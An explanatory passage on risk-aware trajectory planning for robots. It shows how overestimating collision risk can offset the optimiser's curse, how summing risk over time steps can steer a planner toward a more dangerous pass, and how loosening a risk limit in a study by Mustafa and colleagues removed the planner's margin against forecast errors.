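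Overestimating risk offsets the optimiser's curse if the overestimate applies to the chosen trajectory and is large enough. Suppose a planner overestimates every risk twentyfold and has a limit of 5%. A plan passes only if its risk under the forecast is at most 0.25%. If selection and model errors have made that figure one-eighth of the true risk, the true risk is at most 2%, which is still within the limit.

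When a planner minimises risk without a risk limit, multiplying every estimate by twenty doesn't change its choice. If the forecast leaves out a pedestrian, the estimated risk to that pedestrian is zero and stays zero after the multiplication.

The overestimate also varies between trajectories, so it can lead the planner to choose a more dangerous one even when no trajectory's risk is underestimated. Adding risk over steps exaggerates long conflicts most, because it counts the same collision at many steps. Suppose that driving slowly beside a cyclist leads to a collision in 0.2% of futures, with an overlap at ten steps in each, so the sum is 2%. A fast pass by the hidden patch of road leads to a collision in 1% of futures, with an overlap at one step in each, so the sum is 1%. The planner chooses the fast pass, although it is five times as likely to cause a collision.

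Making a planner less cautious can also remove the margin that protected it from errors. When the robot could choose among all three plans, it used the one with the 20% limit about 88% of the time, and its highest computed collision probability was 4.54%. If its forecasts had understated the risk by a factor of two, the true probability would have been about 9%, compared with about 2% under the 5% limit alone. The simulated pedestrians moved as the forecasts assumed, and Mustafa and colleagues leave biased predictions to future work.
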